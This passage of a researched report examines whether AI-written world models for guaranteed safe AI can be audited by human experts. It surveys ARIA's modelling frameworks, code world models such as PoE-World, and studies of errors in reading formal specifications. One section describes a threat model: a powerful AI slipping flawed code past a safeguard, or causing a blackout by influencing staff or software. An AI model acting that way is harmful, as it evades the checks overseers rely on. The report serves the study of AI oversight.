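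The model would also need more than one existing framework. Differential equations suit the epidemic, but the policy module jumps between two states, so it is easier to describe with a state machine. Demand for electricity varies with the weather, so the engineer may want to describe it with probabilities. If nobody can justify a probability that people will obey the lockdown, the model should be able to leave that probability out. The 2024 thesis listed five families of language for the framework to unify: differential equations, Markov processes (which move between states at random), hybrid systems (which mix jumps with continuous change), Petri nets and probabilistic models.

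Engineers already had languages for building models out of components. In *Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) considered two of them, Modelica and DTDL, which people use for digital twins (computer models of particular physical systems). He judged that neither could adequately express probabilistic models of real-world systems, let alone proofs about an AI controller for them.

A framework that supports many languages makes the model harder to audit, because neighbouring modules are more likely to use different ones. An engineer who can read differential equations may be unable to read a probabilistic program. Each expert can work in a familiar language, but somebody has to understand both languages where the modules meet.

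Choosing one language for everybody would create other problems. Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025), an essay about public disagreements, warns that an approved language excludes people who can't express themselves in it and encourages overconfidence. It presents CatColab as a single way of constructing languages, formal enough to describe translations between them. But the essay denies that there is any "ground truth" to compare models with, whereas Dalrymple wanted people to be able to treat an audited model as ground truth about what might happen. A safety proof has to rely on a particular model, and translating between the epidemiologist's model and the engineer's may show where they differ but not which one the proof should use.

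### The bet on category theory

ARIA hopes to build this framework with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them and how those maps combine. The main reason, Ammann writes in the 2026 thesis, is that Petri nets, electronic circuits and several other notations are all diagrams in the mathematical sense of "collections of objects related under specific rules". If mathematicians can work out how to connect such diagrams in general, they do not have to start again for every new language.

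Libkind and Myers list questions that any theory of systems has to answer, including what counts as a system, what its interface is, and how systems combine through their interfaces. They don't define a system themselves. Someone who models with differential equations answers these questions differently from someone who models with state machines, but the answers take the same mathematical form. Their paper covers systems that connect by wiring outputs to inputs, by sharing variables, and by gluing diagrams together.

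It also covers maps between systems, which could matter for an audit. An engineer may want to replace a detailed model of every power station with the single formula 16 + 24*a*. Saying that the formula is an acceptable simplification makes a claim about a map from the detailed system to the simple one. According to Libkind and Myers, some earlier theories had no such maps between systems with different interfaces, while others had them but obscured the wiring and required every interface to divide into inputs and outputs.

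Dalrymple compared the possible result with the relational algebra that became the foundation of modern databases after 1970. The comparison is appealing because millions of people now use databases without knowing the algebra, but it describes a hope. Libkind and Myers prove that constructions of this kind exist and fit together, but they do not show whether a grid engineer would find a model built on them easier to check than one in Modelica.

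### What the funded work had delivered by 2026

ARIA asked its theory teams for a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, the mathematician John Baez wrote that integrating the teams' different formalisms would have been a huge job. He reported that ARIA had released all but a few teams from the main project to pursue their own work. The remaining effort would go into software for programming with category theory, Libkind and Myers's theory, and example applications. A 300-page account of how it all works was due by September 2026. Baez was following the project from outside and apologised in advance for errors.

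That September, *SDCPNs*, a post in the programme's online notebook (ARIA SgAI Notebook, 2026), described a more specific common language called stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, which extend ordinary Petri nets. Tokens carry data, so a token for a food product can record its expiry date, and a transition can ship the product to a customer only if it has at least a year left before it expires. Transitions can happen after random delays, and the data on a token can change continuously while the token waits. The post applies the language to an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. This is a narrower goal than a framework for every modelling language, but Dalrymple had already listed these nets among the programme's theoretical problems in 2024.

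CatColab is the part of this work that a domain expert could try. *CatColab* (Patterson, 2024), the announcement, gives its developers' aim as making modelling accessible to people with no training in category theory or in mathematics generally. The user writes a model in a notebook, in one of several languages that CatColab calls logics. The January 2026 release made it possible to use one model inside another, at first only for the simpler logics. It also offered three ways to analyse a Petri net: simulating average behaviour, simulating individual random events, and checking whether the system can reach a given condition.

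Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6*, released in June 2026, lets users connect models in every logic by sharing variables. It also adds a diagram of which variables the components share, which is directly relevant to auditing the connections. Another new feature lets users build systems of polynomial differential equations, combine them, see the resulting equations and simulate them. The epidemic module would fit this format because its terms only multiply and add variables, but the policy module would not, because a switch at 1 per cent is not a polynomial.

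The release notes describe combining models written in the same logic, but the full lockdown example would need to combine models written in different logics. On this evidence, CatColab did not yet have the interoperability that Dalrymple asked for. Its support for more advanced simulation was also at an early stage. CatColab was connected to an existing family of scientific modelling packages, but only one proof-of-concept analysis used the connection. In January the developers had written that CatColab was ready for serious conversations with experts from other disciplines. The software worked by then, but that does not show that such experts could use it to find mistakes.

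Other teams were building supporting infrastructure. In *Introducing GAIOS*, the research lab Ink & Switch described its platform as a common foundation on which teams could combine their modelling and simulation tools. According to Manifund's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, the lab also aimed to build a data store whose contents people could audit and tools to speed up the mathematicians' research.

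### Three meanings of "human-readable"

ARIA's programme includes models that are human-readable in three different senses, which place different demands on an auditor.

Some of the models are text that a specialist can read. CatColab's method for using one model inside another is based on a formal language called DoubleTT, in which `g1 : Graph & [ .V := V]` means roughly "take a copy of Graph, call it g1, and make its V the same as the V here". Someone who knows the notation can see exactly which variable the copy shares with the rest of the model, but an epidemiologist who hadn't learned it could not, even if the model were about epidemics.

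Diagrams are easier for domain experts to follow because they leave things out. An ecologist needs no mathematics to notice that an arrow from foxes to grass should go to rabbits instead. But while a plus sign on the arrow from prey to predators means that more prey lead to more predators, it does not give the size of the effect. A similar diagram of the lockdown would show that activity raises both infections and demand for electricity, but it would omit the number 24, so the engineer could approve every arrow without seeing that number.

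A world model can also be stored in a format designed for machines, so that people can read it only through a display generated by software. Ammann prefers this arrangement in the 2026 thesis. She wants the system to store programs, specifications and proofs as "structured semantic objects" instead of source files, because AI agents could then search, divide and change very large world models in ways that text does not allow. She writes that AI agents will use the system more heavily than humans will. People would work through an interaction layer that presents the decisions they need to make and keeps the rest clear enough to review.

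The 2024 thesis required the modelling language itself to be readable. In Ammann's version, the stored form can be unreadable as long as the display is readable. Domain experts still help to develop the models.

The change is smaller than it may seem, since the 2024 plan also included special interfaces for auditors, and even a text file needs software to display it. However, a text editor shows every character in the file, while software that displays a model with a hundred thousand rules has to select and summarise. An expert could therefore approve an accurate-looking summary of a faulty module, so auditors would have to trust the display software as well as the model. To reduce this risk, designers could keep that software small enough to verify, as they do with proof checkers. Independent teams could also write separate displays for the same store and compare them.

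Patterson raises a problem with how people and AI systems divide the work, and neither precaution would help with it. He argues that writing a formal model forces people to clarify their ideas, whereas reviewing one is passive and often boring, so reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes. An engineer who writes 16 + 24*a* has to decide which uses of electricity belong in the 16. If an AI system has written the formula, she can approve it without making that decision.

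## What AI systems produce when they write readable world models

For several years, researchers have had language models write world models as program code, nearly always for games. These programs give an idea of what an auditor would receive from an AI author. Because the researchers know the true rules of each game, they can tell exactly where a program goes wrong.

### The propose-and-test loop

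Nearly all of these systems use the same loop. A language model reads a description or record of the world and proposes a program that encodes the world's rules. Other software runs the program on past observations and compares its predictions with what happened. If they differ, the language model receives the error and writes a new version.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early example, an agent that wrote a Python program for the rules of gridworlds, simple games on a board of squares. The agent needed less experience with the games than deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards.

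In WorldCoder, the language model writes a simulation program and then takes no part in running it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Other agents ask a language model to imagine what will happen next. An auditor of WorldCoder's world model therefore has to judge only the program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can independently inspect, replay and verify programs of this kind.

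In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five matches. The model wrote functions that determine which moves are legal, how each move changes the game and what each player can see. The team's software turned every recorded move into small automatic tests. It kept several versions of the program and usually selected one for repair that passed many tests or had been repaired only a few times. Repairs ended when a version passed every test or the budget ran out.

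The team tried ten games, four of which it had invented so that the language model could not have seen their code. A planner used each finished program to look ahead and choose moves. In nine of the ten games, the planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its moves directly. The programs were accurate for every game except gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After 500 calls to the language model, the gin rummy program still failed between a fifth and a quarter of the tests on new moves.

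The card-game records at first included the cards that players could not see. The team then removed these cards from the records, so the tests could check only whether a program's guesses about hidden events fitted what a player had observed. On new bargaining games, the share of guesses that fitted fell from 100 to 67 per cent, although the programs still played about as well. An epidemic resembles this harder version because nobody learns exactly how many people had the disease. A variable that an AI system names "infected" could fit every case report without matching the number of people actually infected.

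### Hundreds of small programs

One program for a whole world gets harder to write and repair as the world gets more complicated. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write hundreds of small programs, each describing one regularity. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, one program sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1 if the player touches a conveyor belt while no button is pressed. The language model explains each regularity in English, then turns the explanation into about ten lines of Python. Anyone who knows the game and a little Python could check one of these programs.

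The software converts each program's output into probabilities. If a program sets a velocity to −1, most of the probability goes to −1 and a little to every other value. If it does not mention a feature of the game, all values of that feature get equal probability, which leaves the other programs' predictions unchanged. The joint prediction is then

*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₁(*x*)^θ₁ × *p*₂(*x*)^θ₂ × *p*₃(*x*)^θ₃ × …

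Here *x* is a possible next value of some feature, *pᵢ*(*x*) is the probability that program *i* gives it, and θ*ᵢ* is that program's weight. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the software divides by a total so that the probabilities add up to one. The software chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable and deletes any program with a weight below 0.01. The agent then plays, collects more records and repeats the process.

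The team gave PoE-World less than a minute of recorded play from each of two games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It also made rearranged versions of the games, such as Pong with three balls and three opponents, but gave PoE-World no recordings of these. The team compared PoE-World with WorldCoder, which used the same planner; PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm; and a language model that chose each move directly.

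| Agent | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma | Montezuma, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponents' when one side reaches 21. PoE-World did best among the agents with little experience, but it still lost by about 12 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means that the agent collected a key, and only PoE-World did. Despite its scores of 100, it didn't always succeed, because the planner involves some chance. Over nine tries, it reached the key five times in the original game and four times in the rearranged one.

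### What the weights decide

Reading every program in a model like this would not tell an auditor what the model predicts, because the prediction also depends on how the model combines the programs. Suppose one program for the power grid predicts demand of 28 gigawatts during a lockdown and another predicts 40 gigawatts during a cold spell. Each gives its own figure a probability of 90 per cent and the other figure 10 per cent. On a cold day in lockdown both programs apply, and if their weights are equal, the model gives each figure 50 per cent.

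Now suppose the lockdown program has a weight of 2 and the cold-spell program a weight of 1. The score for 28 gigawatts is 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 and the score for 40 is 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009, so the model gives 28 a probability of 90 per cent. Swapping the weights gives 40 that probability instead. The programs are the same in both cases, so two experts could each approve one of them without either having approved the prediction for that day.

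Agreement between programs also raises confidence. If two programs both give 28 gigawatts a probability of 90 per cent and each has a weight of 1, the joint probability is about 99 per cent, even if the second program merely repeats the first in different words. Fitting the weights to data should correct this for ordinary days, but there may be no data for a cold day in lockdown. The weights are easy to display, but an engineer can't tell whether a weight of 1.7 is right, as she could with a claim about electricity. She would do better to run the model on days when the programs conflict and judge the predictions.

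In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) measured how much fitted weights matter. Their system, OneLife, combines small programs in a similar way but learns from a single playthrough of a survival game with zombies and tool-making. Given 7 to 11 candidates for the game's next state, OneLife gave the true one the highest probability 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.0 per cent without fitted weights and 8.5 per cent for random guessing. More than half of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the weights. The weights made almost no difference to how closely its simulated states resembled the real ones.

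### Rules that the tests miss

Passing tests is limited evidence that a world model is correct, because an AI author can leave out a rule that the tests never exercise. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak to a small board game. The tiebreak decided only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A language model that had not been told about the tiebreak wrote a program that omitted it. The program could pass every test based on random games if the tiebreak decided none of them, and it agreed with the true game on more than 98 per cent of the positions that a planner considered. But an agent built by hand with the same omission won only 40 per cent of its games, compared with about 50 per cent expected in an even match.

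If a rule matters in a share *r* of random games, the chance that it matters in none of *N* games is (1 − *r*)*ᴺ*. For the tiebreak, that chance is about 60 per cent with 20 games and 8 per cent with 100. By the same formula, an effect that matters on one day in 10,000 would have about a 69 per cent chance of not appearing in ten years of daily grid records.

Even with more examples, including positions in which the tiebreak applied, the language models did not work out the rule, though they correctly encoded rules they had been told. This is a preprint by one author about a few small games, so the result may not hold for other models or subjects. If it does, an AI-written model of a grid will depend heavily on what engineers have already written down. The result is also an argument for human audits, since somebody who knows the game could notice that the tiebreak is missing.

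Omissions were common in a planning language too. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to write formal models from English descriptions of 101 subjects. Each action needed effects and preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen. A generator, for example, might need fuel before it can be started. The researchers deliberately left both out of the descriptions, so the language models had to infer them. The best one, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60 per cent for both on a measure that penalises missing and superfluous items. Most errors were omissions of something essential. The language models dated from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

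The team also let the language models correct their work using error messages from a syntax checker. With three attempts, the share of GPT-4o-mini's world models that were valid rose from 48.5 to 72.3 per cent. But a syntax checker cannot detect that a world model has omitted a generator's need for fuel. When the team asked a language model to find such errors, its judgments matched those of human annotators only slightly more often than chance.

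### From games to grids and epidemics

All these game experiments had a complete and correct version of the rules to test against, which doesn't exist for a grid or an epidemic. The researchers could also replay the game as often as they liked and read its exact state. Even so, Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair by hand the software that identified objects on the screen, and said that this made it infeasible to cover all Atari games. *Mind-Studio* (2026) applied the loop to more Atari games, including some with randomly moving obstacles, but these are still very different from public health problems.

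*Agentic World Modeling*, a survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that researchers can often check a model of a physical system against equations or a simulator, but in much of science they know only part of the mechanism and have to compare the model with new observations. A power grid falls between the two. Engineers understand how current flows through a line much better than they understand how many people will stay at home. They can't cause a national blackout to test the model, and an epidemic happens only once under any given set of conditions.

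### Whether an accurate model can stay readable

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI expect world models to become unreadable long before they are accurate enough to constrain a powerful AI system. Suppose such a system writes code with a security flaw that nobody else knows about. If the world model cannot distinguish this code from safe code, the safeguard must either allow both or block both. The critics argue that the world model would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI system to distinguish them, and nobody knows how to write down that much intelligence in a readable form.

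PoE-World gives this objection some support. Its model of Montezuma's Revenge captured the game better than WorldCoder's, which let the player fly around the screen, but it had more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. The longer model still covered only how objects move in part of an old video game.

Defenders reply that the world model has to predict only the variables that matter for the safety specification, and only for actions the AI system can take. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a certain size without modelling the climate. Critics answer that existing tools already handle such cases, and that in harder cases a safety variable may depend on almost anything.

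Both sides have a point, as the grid controller example shows. If the controller can only set the output of power stations, the model needs a bound on how fast demand can rise but not an explanation of why it rises, so the model could be fairly short. If the same AI system also writes instructions for the stations' staff or updates their software, it could cause a blackout through anything the staff believe or the software does, and the model would have to cover all of that. The reply is therefore good for AI systems with a narrow range of actions and gets weaker as the range widens.

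The game experiments support the idea that relevance matters more than general accuracy. PoE-World's model predicted the whole next observation correctly in only 31 per cent of test frames from Montezuma's Revenge, but the agent using it reached the key in five of nine tries. When the team removed some rules that excluded physically impossible scenes, accuracy fell only to 30 per cent, but the agent reached the key only twice. In Aguilar Martín's game, a model with accuracy above 98 per cent was not good enough. So somebody has to know which errors matter for the specification, and they can't learn that from an overall accuracy score.

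Defenders also reply that the model can leave human behaviour nondeterministic. In the lockdown example, the model can let activity take any value from 0.5 to 1, so nobody has to predict how many people will obey. Demand then lies anywhere between 28 and 40 gigawatts, a range an engineer can quickly read and judge. The drawback is that plans have to be more cautious, which here could mean keeping 12 gigawatts of flexible capacity available.

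That may be acceptable, but the same method fails for the code with the security flaw, because the safeguard will block all unfamiliar code if the model leaves open whether it is harmful. The method also fails if the list of human behaviours includes operators shutting down half the power stations at once, because no controller could then prevent a blackout. Whoever removes that item from the list is predicting that operators won't do it. Nondeterminism makes a model easier to read where caution has few drawbacks and people have good reasons for the bounds, but someone still has to predict how people will behave.

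Together, the replies make a readable model plausible for a controller with few possible actions, but they do not answer the objection for a general-purpose AI system that can write code or persuade people.

### Who draws the boundaries between modules

A readable model is easy to divide among experts only if its modules match their expertise. In these experiments, the AI systems mostly did not choose the module boundaries. Lehrach and colleagues required the functions to follow OpenSpiel, a standard format for games that separates functions by task, so somebody checking how castling works in chess would have to read both the function for legal moves and the function for their results. Piriyakulkij and colleagues told the language model to have each program change only one attribute of one type of object. In Text2World, people supplied the names and descriptions of the actions.

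OneLife's software compared the game's state before and after each step, then prompted the language model to write a separate rule for each attribute that had changed. A fight, which a player would think of as one event, became one rule for the loss of health and another for the enemy's movement.

Games involve few specialities for modules to match, so none of this shows whether an AI author would separate epidemiology from grid engineering. But OneLife's method would split the epidemic module in an awkward place. New infections, 0.3*a* × *s* × *i* per day, lower the susceptible share *s* and raise the infected share *i* by the same amount. The method would produce one rule for the fall in *s* and another for the rise in *i*. If an AI system later changed 0.3 to 0.25 in the first rule only, the model would add more infected people than it removed susceptible ones. Each rule would still look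 reasonable by itself, and an epidemiologist would probably notice the mismatch only if she saw the two together.

Hidden variables make separation harder still. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided them because every program would depend on them, so adding one could mean revising every program. Their programs used the full record of past observations instead. But an epidemiologist would find it hard to model an epidemic without the true number of infected people, which no record contains and several modules would need.

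Designers could avoid some of these problems by asking experts to choose the module boundaries and giving those to the AI system, much as Lehrach and colleagues gave theirs a list of functions. An epidemiologist would then get all the epidemic's rules in one module. But boundaries that follow existing specialities may leave nobody responsible for an effect that crosses them, such as the lockdown's effect on repair crews.

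## How well experts can check a single module

Suppose the designers draw the boundaries well, so that each expert receives all the rules of her own subject in one module. She then has to decide whether the module is right. The policy module's rule, a lockdown whenever more than 1 per cent of people are infected, shows why this is harder than it sounds. Checking it involves three tasks:

- Reading: work out what the text means. For this rule, that takes a few seconds.
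- Tracing consequences: see how the module will behave. If the infected share alternates between 0.99 and 1.01 per cent, the module switches the lockdown on and off every other day.
- Judging truth: decide whether the world works like that. Governments do not behave this way, but nobody could learn that from the text.

A person can manage one of these tasks and fail at the next. Experiments have mostly tested reading and tracing consequences, and mostly with safety specifications instead of world models. Specifications are easier to check in one respect, because they are usually much shorter.

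### Reading the text

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a small language for describing what happens over time. Engineers often use it to write specifications. G(*x*) means that *x* holds at every step, F(*x*) that it holds at least once, and X(*x*) that it holds at the next step. The formula *x* U *y* means that *y* eventually holds and that *x* holds until then. For example, G(not *blackout*) forbids blackouts.

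In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied what people misunderstand about LTL. Two of them had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the language, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. Over two years, the team questioned 158 students from a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods, who had met LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. They made errors in all three exercises, most often when writing formulas.

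This is mildly encouraging for audits of AI-written modules, because the AI system writes them and people only have to read. But the formulas were short, and the researchers made errors similar to the students'. The team also found that some errors were misconceptions about the language rather than slips. A second reader will probably catch a slip, but two readers who learned the language the same way may share a misconception.

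Readers also find it harder to work out a specification's consequences than to interpret its symbols. In an experiment by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course interpreted symbols in the language Z correctly 89 per cent of the time. They were right about logical implications 79 per cent of the time, and about operations that the specification left incomplete 63 per cent of the time.

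### Tracing the consequences

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors, so the three ran such a test.

The 62 participants were members of the public and some people who knew formal methods. Each looked at 30 situations in a simple game of capture the flag, in which robots on a grid had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. Each situation came with a specification for the robots' plans in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can express time limits and measured quantities. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

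Participants answered 45 per cent correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every plan they permitted would win, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss.

Suppose, for example, that a robot must reach its goal within 30 steps to win, but the specification only requires it to arrive within 40. A reader who imagines the robot walking straight to the goal in 12 steps will see that it wins and approve the specification. But a robot that arrives at step 35 also meets the specification, and it loses. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped after finding one plan that worked. An auditor who does this with a safety-critical module will approve a specification even if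 it also allows unsafe behavior.

Expertise in formal methods helped only a little. The 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Confidence would therefore be almost useless for judging whether an organisation's most experienced auditors were right.

The team also showed the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the team found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Translating a module into plain language may make experts more comfortable without making them more accurate.

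In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people work harder at the task. In a similar game, 55 participants each judged ten specifications, this time only as "valid" or "invalid". Before answering "valid", some of them had to steer the robot through three trajectories that met the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to produce one that met it and lost. For one group, a program also checked whether each trajectory met the specification.

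| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No trajectories required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It does show that some extra effort would not bring most people close to full accuracy in one session.

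The trajectories also suggest why the effort achieved so little. Participants who approved an invalid specification were more likely to have produced trajectories that met it. They had apparently understood the specification well enough to find safe examples, and then took those examples as evidence that it was safe. One participant instead looked for unsafe examples by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs train them to find loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

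### What an expert's knowledge adds

Participants in these experiments lacked a domain expert's main advantage, years of experience with the subject, because the researchers had invented the games and decided what counted as winning. A grid engineer who reads that normal demand is 58 gigawatts when it is really 40 will object at once, however well or poorly she understands logic. Newcomers' low scores on the games therefore do not show that she would do badly with a module about grids.

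But knowledge of the subject can also mislead. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter, in which computer scientists trained in Z sometimes reasoned about the real things a specification mentioned instead of following its logic. An epidemiologist who finds a variable called "infected" may likewise think of everyone who is infected, when the module might use the name only for people who have tested positive. Differences like this are easier to overlook when the names look familiar.

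Seeing inside a model can also make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) argues that researchers can't measure interpretability directly, only outcomes such as whether people can predict what a model will do and detect its errors. The study varied the number of factors a model used and whether people could see how it worked. People were better at predicting a model's output when the model was transparent and used few factors. But transparency made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much information to take in.

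Auditors could reduce this risk by asking the expert for her own prediction before showing her the module. If she writes down that demand should be about 40 gigawatts, she is unlikely to overlook a figure of 58.

### What mathematicians get wrong when the proofs are right

Formal mathematics already divides the work between people and machines much as guaranteed safe AI would. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program checks every proof. People still have to check that the definitions and the theorem statement express what they intended. This should be easier than auditing a world model, since a mathematical statement is usually short and has a definite intended meaning.

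Even so, errors in formal statements are common. miniF2F is a collection of 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, each stated in English and in a formal language such as Lean. Researchers had used it for years to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the English and Lean versions differed for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove as written, for reasons such as missing brackets or the wrong function. Many others were easier than the original problem because somebody had dropped part of the question or added a helpful assumption.

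A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that is impossible to prove. People may look for the error when every attempt at a proof fails, but a successful proof gives them no reason to look. One AI system proved 26 of 36 badly simplified statements but only 7 of them after the correction.

World models have the same asymmetry. If a module exaggerates how fast demand can rise, the proof fails and the error attracts attention. Understating it makes the proof more likely to succeed, so the verifier helps the expert least with the errors that matter most.

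Language models were unreliable substitutes for human reviewers. Ospanov and colleagues used a language model to judge Lean statements that an AI translator had selected from up to 128 attempts per problem. The model accepted about 97 per cent, while Lean experts accepted 66 per cent of the same statements. When the translator made only one attempt per problem, the model was usually stricter than the experts, so a fixed correction for leniency would not work. Newer models would probably do better.

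Expert review reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them about unsolved problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and outside specialists audited the first set before its release. Contributors have still had to fix 291 statements that did not express the intended meaning. A later audit of 100 statements, including some simple ones, found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of these differed slightly from the intended problem but still made sense, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than the intended claim.

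The project sorts such errors by where they come from, and each source has a counterpart in a world model:

- Translation: the informal statement is clear, but the formal version departs from it. An AI system might copy 24 from a report on electricity demand as 42.
- Missing detail: the informal statement is accurate but relies on something that specialists take for granted. The report might not mention that its figures exclude public holidays.
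- A faulty source: the informal statement itself is not what its author meant, or is wrong. The report's own estimate might be mistaken.

Someone who knows Lean but not the mathematics can fix translation errors most easily and errors in the source least easily. Domain experts are therefore most useful when comparing a module with its sources is not enough to check it. Formalising a statement can also expose gaps that experts overlooked. For example, after several attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems, mathematicians discovered that it needed extra conditions and rewrote the original.

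Audits could also copy the collection's practice of having contributors write and review statements before anyone claims to have proved them. When OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time, its Lean version used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes, so OpenAI was not free to choose a statement that suited its proof. Experts could similarly agree on what a grid module must predict before an AI system writes it. The system then could not weaken the module to make the proof easier without failing one of their requirements.

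### When the display misleads the reader

An auditor can also read carefully and still approve the wrong formula, because two different stored formulas may look the same on screen. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk called a proof assistant "Pollack-inconsistent" if it can display a correctly proved theorem in a form that looks false. The name refers to Randy Pollack, who had written about when people should believe a machine-checked proof.

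This can happen when the display leaves out what kind of number a formula is about. The natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. "2 − 3 = 0" is then a true theorem, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction will think it is false. The opposite mistake is more serious for an audit. Suppose a grid module stores supply and demand as natural numbers, and the specification requires that supply minus demand never fall below zero. An engineer would read this as a ban on shortages. But when demand exceeds supply, the module calculates the difference as 0, so the specification holds however large the shortage is.

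Wiedijk's remedy was to make sure that a system can read back every formula it displays and recover the original. This works well for a complete display but not for a summary, which leaves things out on purpose. The designers of the interaction layer in Ammann's thesis could use this test on each rule that appears on the screen, but they would need another way to check the selection of rules. Even a perfect display of the subtraction rule helps only a reader who knows how Lean subtracts.

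### Judging examples instead of formulas

Experts might do better if they judged a module's behaviour and left the formulas to software. An epidemiologist reading the lockdown rule may not consider what happens when the infected share hovers around 1 per cent, but she would see the problem immediately if a program showed her the resulting lockdowns. ARIA's work on interaction relies heavily on this idea. Ammann also wants software to help people express knowledge that is tacit or divided among several people.

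The best support comes from programming. Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can decide whether a specification is right, because only the user knows what they intended. He therefore wants software to ask the user as few questions as possible and to choose them well. TiCoder, a system he helped develop, has a language model write several versions of a program and then looks for inputs on which their outputs differ.

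Suppose a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might show the user the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the output [2, 2]. If the user marks that output as wrong, TiCoder discards the versions of the code that keep duplicates. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it, and they found the work less demanding with the tool. The study was small, used short programming exercises and came from the team that built TiCoder, but the effect is far larger than any Hurley and colleagues observed.

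The results may differ because of who chose the examples. Hurley's participants had to invent their own and often chose reassuring ones, whereas TiCoder looked for cases that would separate a right interpretation from a wrong one. The participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. But Hurley and colleagues do recommend that software search for edge cases, such as trajectories that only just meet a specification.

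*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) extends the idea so that the user never has to read a formula. Its program lists every formula, up to a certain size, that agrees with the user's answers so far. It then picks two of them and finds a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids, and the user decides whether that sequence is acceptable. For a delivery robot, the question might be whether the robot may pick up two objects before delivering one. After each answer, the program removes every formula that conflicts with it.

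In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found the right one every time when it compared all the rivals. After ten initial examples, it needed answers to only about six questions on average, even though it sometimes started with millions of candidates. But the "user" in these tests was another program that had been given the right formula. A person will sometimes answer wrongly, and a single wrong answer would eliminate the right formula, because the method discards every formula that conflicts with an answer. The method also can't find the right formula unless it is among the candidates.

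That last condition matters most for world models. Questions chosen to separate rival versions can settle a disagreement between them, but they cannot reveal an error that every version shares. If a language model writes ten versions of a grid module and all ten ignore the cold, they will predict the same demand on a freezing day, so asking about such a day would not help the software choose between them. The language models that missed the tiebreak in Aguilar Martín's board game could have failed in this way. The engineer therefore needs time to propose her own situations as well as answer the software's questions.

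Software can also test whether the expert's examples are demanding enough. Lahiri describes a specification for the shared-elements program that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates. An automated check that replaced correct results with wrong ones showed that an empty list would satisfy the specification for any inputs. Across the whole set, such checks found three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves.

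A similar check for the grid module would be to change 24 to 42 and see whether any of the engineer's examples failed. If none did, her approval would mean little. The check would measure the quality of the audit, but it could not show that 24 is correct.

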